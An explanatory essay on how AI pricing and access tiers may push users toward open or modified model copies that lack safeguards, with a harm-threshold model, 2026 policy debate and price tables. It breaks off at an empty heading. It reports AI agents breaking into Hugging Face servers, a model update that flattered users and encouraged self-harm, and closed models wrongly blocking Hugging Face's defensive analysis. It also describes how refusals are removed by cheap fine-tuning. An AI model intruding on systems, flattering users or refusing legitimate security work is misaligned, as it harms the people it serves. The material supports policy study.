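# How Access Tiers and Pricing Affect the Use of AI Model Copies Without Safeguards

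## Model weights, safeguards and the ways people get access

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly sell them as online services. A customer sends a question or a piece of code, and the model runs on the company's computers and returns a reply. The company decides who can be a customer, what they pay and which requests it will serve. Other models are files that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see how they are used. Some people who cannot afford the online services, or are refused access to them, use these files instead. Do higher prices and tighter rules lead more people to do this, and do the copies they use still have any protection against misuse? These are mostly questions about behaviour, but the answers also depend on what a model is and where its protections are located.

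### What the weights are and what it takes to run them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until a program that combines them with an input text produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys is contained in the weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training.

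Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. The finished model has 117 billion weights. Storing most of them at 4.25 bits each shrinks the file to about 61 gigabytes, so it fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion weights and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have.

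Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the other end of the range. Its download page gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights and lists it for a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the same 4.25 bits per weight, the file would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes and need nineteen of those 80-gigabyte chips, not counting working space. Each model uses only some of its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion, and K3 uses 104 billion, according to Nvidia, which offers K3 on its own machines. That smaller number largely determines how much computing each token takes, but the whole file still has to fit in memory. Few people therefore own hardware that could run K3, although anyone may download it.

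Most users need none of this hardware, because they use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on a provider's machines. Chat apps work in much the same way but have a friendlier interface. In both cases, the provider sends back the answer and the weights stay on its machines. A user who has downloaded a copy of the weights can run the model offline.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only as a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Leaked weights circulate without the developer's permission. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. The weights are the part that matters for running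 or altering a model.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Developers guard against misuse both in the model itself and in the service around it. In the later stages of training, they teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and this behavior becomes part of the weights. For the service, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers, separate models that read what users send and what the main model produces, and can block content that breaks the rules. In some of OpenAI's launches, this checking used as much as 16% of all the computing. Developers also use slower measures, such as keeping records, investigating suspicious use and closing accounts. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The company could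 also block queries on hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a different model, which it said happened in under 5% of sessions.

A provider can remove this outer layer without changing the model. Anthropic (2026) sells its September 2026 model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with more permissive safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, for users Anthropic has vetted. The British and American government institutes that publish jointly as UK AISI / CAISI tested closed American models in July 2026 with the system-level safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do with fewer refusals.

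Downloaded weights don't include the safeguards a provider runs around its model. OpenAI says in its model card that once the gpt-oss weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that businesses wanting the protections of its API may have to build their own. They can use gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also free to download and is meant for this purpose. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable such tools. A company can therefore use its own filter to restrain its customers, but the filter doesn't restrain the company itself.

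A model's refusals come with its weights, but users can weaken or remove them. Özcan and colleagues write that users can alter a published model's behaviour with "minimal cost and effort". Casper and colleagues write that, with enough work, people can undo the safeguards of any model whose weights they hold, so developers can at most make this onerous. A well-meaning user can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it to a harmless task. A modified copy is one that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses.

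Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than adding defences after training, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge must put it back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method resisted tampering ten times as well as those defences. But the record is mixed. Casper and colleagues find the method promising for whole fields of science but poor for habits such as refusing. They also mention a test on gpt-oss in which it did not work, and leave open whether it can help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

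### Six ways to use a model

An access tier is a level of service that a provider defines by price, usage limit, identity check or permitted purpose. Vetted access is a tier with fewer restrictions, open only to users the provider has checked. A hosted open model is an open-weight model that someone sells as an online service, with whatever safeguards the host chooses to apply. Including copies on the user's own machine, there are six arrangements, which differ in who can still act against misuse.

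| Arrangement | Who can refuse a request | Who can see misuse | Who can ban a user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid or free service (closed model) | The model, through its training; the developer, through its filters | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Vetted access (closed model) | As above, with fewer refusals in approved fields | The developer, which also knows who the user is | The developer, which can end the approval | The developer |
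| Open model hosted by its developer | The model; the developer, if it runs filters | The developer, on its own service | The developer, from its own service only | The developer, from its own service only |
| Open model hosted by a third party | The model, if the host has not modified it; the host, if it runs filters | The host, if it looks | The host, from its own service only | The host, from its own service only |
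| Unmodified copy on the user's machine | The model | Nobody but the user | Nobody | Nobody |
| Modified copy on the user's machine | Nobody | Nobody but the user | Nobody | Nobody |

Providers of closed models do use these powers. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. Closed models can also be shut down entirely, for good reasons or bad. Quartz (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos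 5 were shut down only days after Anthropic introduced them.

The safeguards on a hosted open model depend on which host the user chooses. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a small independent study, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on its developer's own service, where a filter was active, and on a third-party host that ran the official weights without a filter. NVIDIA applies its own terms of service to its K3 trial. A user banned by one host can switch to another, or download the weights and run the model themselves.

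The bottom two rows of the table are slightly too strong. Websites that store models can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual users, though a motivated person will find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Licences can forbid certain uses, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits. If a user runs the weights on a rented cloud server, the cloud provider could end the rental, even if it never reads the user's prompts. A developer can also withhold its next model, as Alibaba did with an edition of its flagship Qwen series, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

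### What counts as an unsafeguarded copy

An unsafeguarded copy is a copy of model weights, whether leaked, open or modified, that runs without effective safeguards in it or around it. Whether safeguards are effective depends on the kind of request, because a model may refuse to help with one kind of harm and readily help with another. The term applies regardless of how capable the model is, so it includes a small, weak model that refuses nothing but may be of little use to anyone who wants to do damage.

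An unmodified download of gpt-oss-20b is not an unsafeguarded copy under the definition above. Nobody monitors its use, but it still refuses a wide range of requests because OpenAI trained it to. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, would probably disagree. He told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", since users can bypass them. He seems to be right about determined attackers, but the claim is too strong for everyone else. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards, and a student who downloads a model to save a subscription fee has no particular reason to try. Cappos's standard would count every move from a paid service to an open-weight model as a move to an unsafeguarded copy, but whether people who switch end up using one is a question that needs evidence.

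A model can lack effective safeguards even if no one has modified it. UK AISI / CAISI tested K3 a few days before its weights were due for release, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. If K3 complied with such requests as a hosted service, a copy run outside that service presumably will too. An unmodified K3 therefore meets the definition of a copy without safeguards for hacking, whether or not it refuses requests about poisons.

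A hosted open model with almost no filtering is harder to classify. Agarwal's third-party host served the official weights, which kept whatever refusals Moonshot AI had trained into them, so the service counts the same as an unmodified copy run at home. If the host instead serves a copy with those refusals removed, nothing refuses harmful requests. The host could read the traffic and close accounts, but if it never does, it makes sense to count the service as an unsafeguarded copy. Unlike a file on a laptop, though, the service is run by a business that can be regulated. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Hosts are plausibly one of them.

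A stolen account on a closed service is the easiest of the three cases to classify, because the thief gets no copy of the model. The thief uses the provider's model with its refusals, filters and logs still running, and the provider can close the account as soon as it notices. The identity check has failed, which can be serious if the account has vetted access, because the service then refuses fewer requests. The remedy is better account security, and publishing or withholding weights would not affect the problem. Someone who tricks a closed model into answering a forbidden question also has no copy. They have got past a safeguard on a service that the provider still controls.

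### Four grounds for keeping people out

Providers exclude people, or hold them to a lower tier, on grounds of price, place, identity and purpose.

Price is the most obvious barrier to access. Forrester lists Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens the user sends and $50 per million the model writes. Usage limits are related to price because a user who reaches one must usually pay more or wait. Subscribers to several Anthropic plans had Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, 2026, and needed credits after that. Companies and governments can also restrict access based on the customer's location. Ding and Anderson describe a draft Chinese rule that could limit the deployment abroad of models that officials judge "world-leading".

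Identity means who the customer is and whether they can prove it, and purpose means what they want to do. A provider can enforce limits on purpose by approving projects in advance or by filtering each request. Filters sometimes block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards mistook the analysis for an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead.

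A provider can restrict access to one product on several of these grounds at once. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as available only in the United States, to certain organisations, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The reason a person was denied access or refused a request affects which substitute they need. Someone who cannot pay, or who lives in a country the provider does not serve, mostly wants a working model, and an ordinary open-weight model with its refusals intact will often do. If a provider refused someone's request because of its purpose, an unmodified open-weight model may refuse it too, which gives that person a reason to look for a copy that does not refuse.

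## The argument that restricting access can increase harm

Developers restrict their services partly to prevent misuse. When a provider refuses a request or closes an account, it hopes that the person behind it will give up. Some people won't. They may find a copy of another model that refuses less and that no company monitors, and if enough of them do this, the restriction could cause more harm than it prevents. The argument turns on displacement, the movement of users from a restricted service to a substitute. For displacement to make a restriction backfire, five things have to be true:

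1. Prices and rules keep some people from using a closed model.
2. Those people can get hold of a substitute.
3. A material share of them move to it.
4. The substitute lacks safeguards.
5. Their use of it does more harm than the restriction prevents.

The argument requires that restrictions drive people away from a service and that those same people turn to modified copies. A student who can't afford a subscription and a fraudster whose requests the service keeps refusing may both leave, but the student has no use for a modified copy. Evidence that students leave over price doesn't show that fraudsters do.

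### Objections to the five premises

Few restrictions shut anyone out completely. A customer who can't afford the strongest closed model can usually buy a cheaper one or use a free service, where the provider still runs its filters. Anthropic can pass a query that Fable 5 blocks to a different model, so a refused customer may still get some kind of answer. If most restrictions only move people from one safeguarded service to another, they don't push people toward copies without safeguards, as the argument assumes. This objection is weaker for people in countries that a provider doesn't serve, since they can't use its lower tiers either.

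People can easily reach a substitute at the moment, even if they lack the hardware to run a large model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. But the supply could shrink. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. China's draft export controls could go further. Their thresholds include two trillion weights, which K3 exceeds, and a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The controls would not cover access through an API. If they take effect in that form, someone abroad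 who wants to replace the best American service may find only a Chinese service, whose provider can also refuse requests and close accounts. The rules would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

It is also unclear how many of the people a service turns away use a substitute model. They could instead do the work by hand, use a search engine or drop the project. The popularity of open-weight models doesn't show how many do switch, because many of their users would have chosen them whatever the closed services charged. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese models win customers largely on price, which suggests that some people switch when a closed service costs too much. However, a company that switches to a cheaper hosted open-weight model to summarise its invoices is not using a copy without safeguards.

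Modified copies do lack safeguards, but this is much less true of ordinary downloads, which most people have no reason to alter. The closed service may also be less well protected than the argument assumes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on as few as ten harmful examples. They did this through OpenAI's own paid interface for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning also weakened the refusals of Meta's open-weight Llama-2. Those models are now old, but wherever a provider sells fine-tuning, the gap between its service and a modified copy depends partly on how well it checks what customers train the model to do.

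Even if some people get unsafeguarded copies, they may not do much damage, because the copy is often weaker than the best closed model and the user has to supply everything else. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it open files and run code on its own. But *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker doesn't need a very good model. Criminals who want money can attack thousands of targets at almost no extra cost per attempt, so they still profit if most attempts fail. For this kind of crime, a model with half the skill could do much more than half the harm. This probably doesn't apply to building a biological weapon, where each attempt is slow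 and expensive and one wrong step can ruin it.

### Gomes's three regimes

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, published his paper in April 2026. He is mainly concerned with countries that can't train advanced models. He cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found in 2024 that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips AI needs. For other countries, he argues, published weights are one of the few ways to get AI that a foreign company doesn't control. If governments restrict those weights without offering an alternative, he expects people to use AI informally, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western regulation.

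Gomes sets out three regimes. In the first, governments restrict access without offering an alternative, and use moves to places where nobody can audit it. In the second, they combine restriction with monitored cloud computing and subsidised access. More people then stay where someone can check what they do, although those who specifically want to avoid oversight still leave. In the third, which he prefers, the weights circulate freely and controls in the chips record or limit how people use them. One such proposal, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate checking processor on each AI chip.

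The second regime is the most relevant to prices and access tiers, because a provider could create a version of it alone by offering a cheap, monitored tier to people it would otherwise turn away. Gomes leaves a gap in the third regime. His first proposed rule would make chips log training runs above a set amount of computing, but he also says that removing a model's refusals takes a negligible amount, so the rule would probably miss that modification. He accepts that chips without such controls will stay in use for years, and that governments could abuse the controls to shut down computing they dislike.

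Gomes warns mainly against limits on open-weight models themselves. Such limits push people away from one source of AI, but they also reduce the number of new models that people can download. Raising the price of a closed service does not reduce that number, so his argument may apply more strongly to such price rises than to the limits he wrote about.

His evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China, which he values at $160 million or more. That figure covers chips the defendants "exported and attempted to export", according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The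 case shows that some buyers will break the law to get a restricted product. But the product was hardware that buyers could use to train or run any model, with or without safeguards. Nobody in the case had lost access to an AI service and switched to a copy.

Gomes also cites a Gartner (2025) survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using "prohibited public GenAI". Employers, not AI providers, had imposed these bans, and the tools were probably mostly ordinary services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner* gives the example of Samsung, which banned generative AI internally after staff shared source code with ChatGPT. An employee who secretly uses ChatGPT is breaking a rule to reach a closed model with filters and logs, which is nearly the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts. Still, the survey makes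 it plausible that people ignore bans on useful tools when they are unlikely to be caught.

The rest of his evidence concerns supply. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers. These facts support the claim that substitutes are available, but they aren't evidence of what users had before or why they changed. In his conclusion, Gomes also mentions "cross-border API substitution" as a sign of displacement but gives no data on it. He claims only that displacement may offset the gains from a restriction. Testing this would require knowing how much displacement occurs and how much would be enough to offset those gains.

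### How much displacement is too much

The second part has a simple answer under some strong assumptions. Let s be the expected harm from one use of the restricted service, and u the expected harm from one use of an unsafeguarded copy. Let d be the displacement rate, the share of the use driven off the service that moves to unsafeguarded copies. Assume for now that the rest stops and does no harm.

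Before the restriction, each of these uses does harm s on average. Afterwards, a share d of them do harm u and the rest do none, so the average is d times u. The restriction therefore lowers harm only if

d × u < s, which is the same as d < s / u.

Suppose a frontier model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm per use. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Its safeguards stop 90% of that, so s is 10. The copy that people can turn to is weaker and does 60 units of harm per use, so u is 60. The threshold for d is 10/60, or one in six. If the provider drives away 100 uses and 10 of them move to copies, harm falls from 1,000 units to 600. If 30 of them move, it rises to 1,800.

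Now suppose that the restricted product is itself a tier without safeguards, so that s is 100. Even if every user moves to a copy, harm per use falls from 100 to 60. The restriction therefore lowers harm at any displacement rate.

The table gives the threshold for other invented values. The restriction lowers harm as long as the displacement rate stays below the figure shown.

| Share of harm that the service's safeguards stop | Copy does 20 | Copy does 60 | Copy does 100 |
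|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 100) | Lowers harm at any rate | Lowers harm at any rate | 100% |
| 50% (s = 50) | Lowers harm at any rate | 83% | 50% |
| 90% (s = 10) | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 99% (s = 1) | 5% | 1.7% | 1% |

When a service has better safeguards, keeping people out of it prevents less harm, and fewer of them need to move to modified copies to cancel that benefit. A high price for Fable 5.1, the stricter version of Anthropic's September 2026 model, could easily do more harm than good if some of the people it deters move to modified copies. Identity checks for Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version, are much easier to defend because its s would lie somewhere between the example's values of 10 and 100.

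The thresholds also fall as open-weight models improve. A restriction that reduces harm while the available copies are weak can start to increase it when a better model is released, even if the provider changes nothing and people are no more likely to leave than before.

The harm per use of a copy must be averaged over the people who actually move to copies, who may be quite unlike the average customer. A displacement rate that counts everyone equally can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a service drives away 95 students, who do no harm anywhere, and five fraudsters, who each do 10 units of harm on the service and would do 60 with a copy. If all the students move to copies and the fraudsters give up, the displacement rate is 95% and harm falls to zero. If only the fraudsters move, the rate is 5%, far below one in six, but total harm rises from 50 to 300.

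Some of the remaining users will switch to another closed service instead of stopping. In the original example, suppose that half of all displaced use goes to a competitor with equally good safeguards. That half does as much harm as before, so the restriction prevents less harm, and the threshold drops from one in six to one in twelve.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition is only about harm, so a restriction can meet it and still be a bad idea. Most people who use AI services do nothing wrong with them. If a higher price makes a small company give up on a useful tool, that loss may be larger than the harm the restriction prevents. The loss can also affect security, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own servers.

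It also leaves out the records that a service keeps. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts over biological weapons and used what it learned from them to improve its safeguards. The company would have learned nothing from those users if they had been running a copy on their own machines. Driving a malicious user off a monitored service can therefore make later crimes harder to stop, even if that person does no more harm with the copy than before.

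Some malicious users will have left closed services before a new restriction begins, because those services already refuse what they regularly want. The restriction can neither displace nor stop these users. If most dangerous users have already left, a further price rise or identity check has little effect on harm and mostly affects legitimate customers. If many still use closed services because the models are better, the restriction's net effect on harm could depend on what share of them it drives to models without safeguards.

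### The public dispute of 2026

The argument over access became public in July 2026, although it was mainly about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. The release of Kimi K3 had prompted reports that the Trump administration might stop American companies from using Chinese open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes. Critics replied that the two companies would benefit if the government made it harder for competitors to publish models.

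On July 24, a group of technology companies published an open letter, which Microsoft hosts on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, according to Lichtenberg (2026). PPC Land later counted 77, and by August 3 there were more than 270. The companies argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that competition spreads the benefits and that customers can keep control of their own data. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders don't notice.

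The letter makes only part of the displacement argument. It warns that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas", but it doesn't claim that people who lose access to a closed service will turn to copies without safeguards. Its stronger arguments are about benefits to legitimate users, which the condition above leaves out. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, and hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI earn more when customers choose open models. Self-interest less easily explains why Google and OpenAI joined, since both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes.

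Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that open models might carry a higher risk of misuse, since developers lose control of them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. As with the students and the fraudsters, a ban can change which models many people use without affecting the few who would misuse them.

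Amodei instead proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stopping large-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. He also proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because they might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence could take years to roll out.

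Mandatory testing would address the harm that copies can do rather than how many people use them. If a test led a developer to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, displacement would matter less. But the tests would have to cover every country that produces strong open models. Amodei acknowledged that China's government would have to take part, and thought this might be possible for biological weapons because testing for them is in China's interest too.

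David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, criticised the closed laboratories more sharply. In posts on X before the letter appeared, he called the leading ones "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He also criticised their safeguards, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His example was 15 security bugs that K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE notes that this example came from one developer's account, not a recognised test.

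Sacks's point about refusals is a version of the displacement argument. If everyone whom an American model refuses can go to K3 and get equally good help, the refusal prevents nothing and the American company loses a customer. But this holds only if the displacement rate is close to 100% and the substitute is just as capable. If some people give up when a model refuses, the refusal still prevents some misuse, and removing it would help every misuser who stayed on the service. His example is more convincing as evidence of lost benefits, because almost everyone wants security bugs fixed.

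*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes another clash between the two men in August. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules so demanding that only a company like Anthropic could easily comply. He argued that a federal AI agency would create queues of models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, and that AI was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thought open models only partly solved this because they still need expensive computing. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

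Other critics of restriction focus more on what it can't achieve. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. The programmer who writes as antirez considered open weights the mildest of the main AI risks, and expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory.

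The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish open-weight versions of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. People who leave closed services because of the price could then choose American models that had been tested before release. They could still remove the refusals after downloading the models, so most of the protection would have to come from the choice of which models to publish.

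## What it costs to use a copy instead of a paid service

The displacement argument depends on the assumption that people who can't pay for a closed model can run a copy of another one. Open weights are free to download, but the user also needs a machine that can run them, the skill and time to set it up, and a willingness to accept worse answers than the best closed models give. Some users also take on legal risk. For the largest open models, the hardware alone usually costs far more than the paid service.

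### What the services charge

Providers bill developers separately for the tokens they send to a model (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026) gives the example of a developer who sends 150,000 tokens of old code to Fable 5 and gets back a 15,000-token review. At the model's original prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, that request costs $2.25.

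The strongest models have become a little cheaper since then. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies also sell much cheaper models. Prices for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of early October 2026, those for GPT-6.2 Sol from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, and those for GPT-6 Luna from The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives prices for two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. The last column of the table shows what the code review above would cost with each model, assuming that every model writes the same amount.

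| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 | $40 | $1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 | $0.90 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $0.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 | $0.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.28 |
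| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.02 |

GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the table, is closed. Its output costs about a ninth as much as GLM-5.2's, though it may not match GLM-5.2 on harder jobs. A guide by IntuitionLabs (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku 5.5, at the same starting price. A customer who finds Fable too expensive can therefore save almost all of what it costs by switching to a cheaper closed model, which still has filters.

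Discounts narrow the gap further. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, which brings Sonnet 5.5 to $1 and $5, close to the list price of GLM-5.2. It also charges 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price when a model rereads text it recently processed, which helps customers who ask many questions about the same large file.

### Why a token's price is not a task's price

A low token price can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they write to finish the same job. Gizmodo notes that a million tokens can't easily be converted into a particular task. It is better to compare the total cost of having several models do the same work. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, reports what it cost to run each model through the whole Intelligence Index, a set of evaluations from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis.

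| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the whole evaluation | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the whole evaluation cost only 29% less because K3 produced so many of them. It generated about 130 million output tokens, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, K3's output tokens account for roughly $1,950 of its $2,437 bill. Much of this text is reasoning that the model generates before it answers, which providers charge for as output.

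K3 is also slow. At the speeds in the table, a 15,000-token review would take K3 more than seven and a half minutes, Fable 5 about three and a half, and GLM-5.2 less than a minute and a half. GLM-5.2 is the bargain of the four, since the evaluation cost less than a third as much with it as with K3. Anyone who moves from a closed model to K3 mainly to save money saves much less than its token price suggests.

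The newest closed models have equal token prices but may differ widely in cost per task. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, with Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a setting called "xhigh", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. Even if the true cost difference is much smaller than twentyfold, a customer could save more by choosing another closed model than by looking for an open one.

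Evaluation costs are comparable only within one version of a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported in June 2026 that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5, far more than Taboga's figure. The cost for Claude Opus 4.8 was also higher in June, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests in between. The Decoder also reported that safeguards add to the price, because customers still pay for requests that a filter on Fable 5 reroutes to Opus 4.8.

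Open models seem cheaper for some kinds of work. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in four versions and repeated five times. As groups, the open and closed models were equally accurate, but the open ones cost substantially less per correct answer. The average cost was about three cents per correct answer, so the saving would matter to a company with millions of questions but hardly at all to a student with ten. All of the models ran on providers' machines, so the result supports using hosted open models but doesn't cover running a copy at home.

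### Subscriptions, free tiers and income

Most people who use AI pay a monthly fee or nothing, rather than a price per token. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, or $17 a month with annual billing, and the larger Max plan starts at $100 a month, according to IntuitionLabs. Hardwareluxx mentions two expensive ChatGPT plans, Pro 200 and Pro 500, presumably named for their monthly prices in dollars.

Free plans offer less use and weaker models than paid plans. AI Toolbox reports that Anthropic's free plan was still available on 20 November 2026, and quotes the company as offering Pro subscribers at least five times as much use in each five-hour session. Anthropic's plan comparison lists Sonnet and Haiku in the free plan, but not Opus or Fable. Pro subscribers get Opus but must buy usage credits for Fable. Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* reports that OpenAI gives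 Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna in its desktop app.

A subscription at the American price is a serious expense in a poor country. Claude Pro would cost a tenth of the income of someone who earns $200 a month, which is more than many workers in low-income countries earn, but less than 1% of the income of someone who earns $3,000. The code review with Fable 5.2 would cost the lower earner about a fifth of a day's pay. AI Toolbox says that Anthropic has no individual student discount on these plans, although some students have other ways to get access.

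A person with almost no money can still use a fairly capable closed model for everyday questions. They can avoid its usage limit by running their own copy of a model, but only if they already have a computer that can run it.

### The hardware a copy needs

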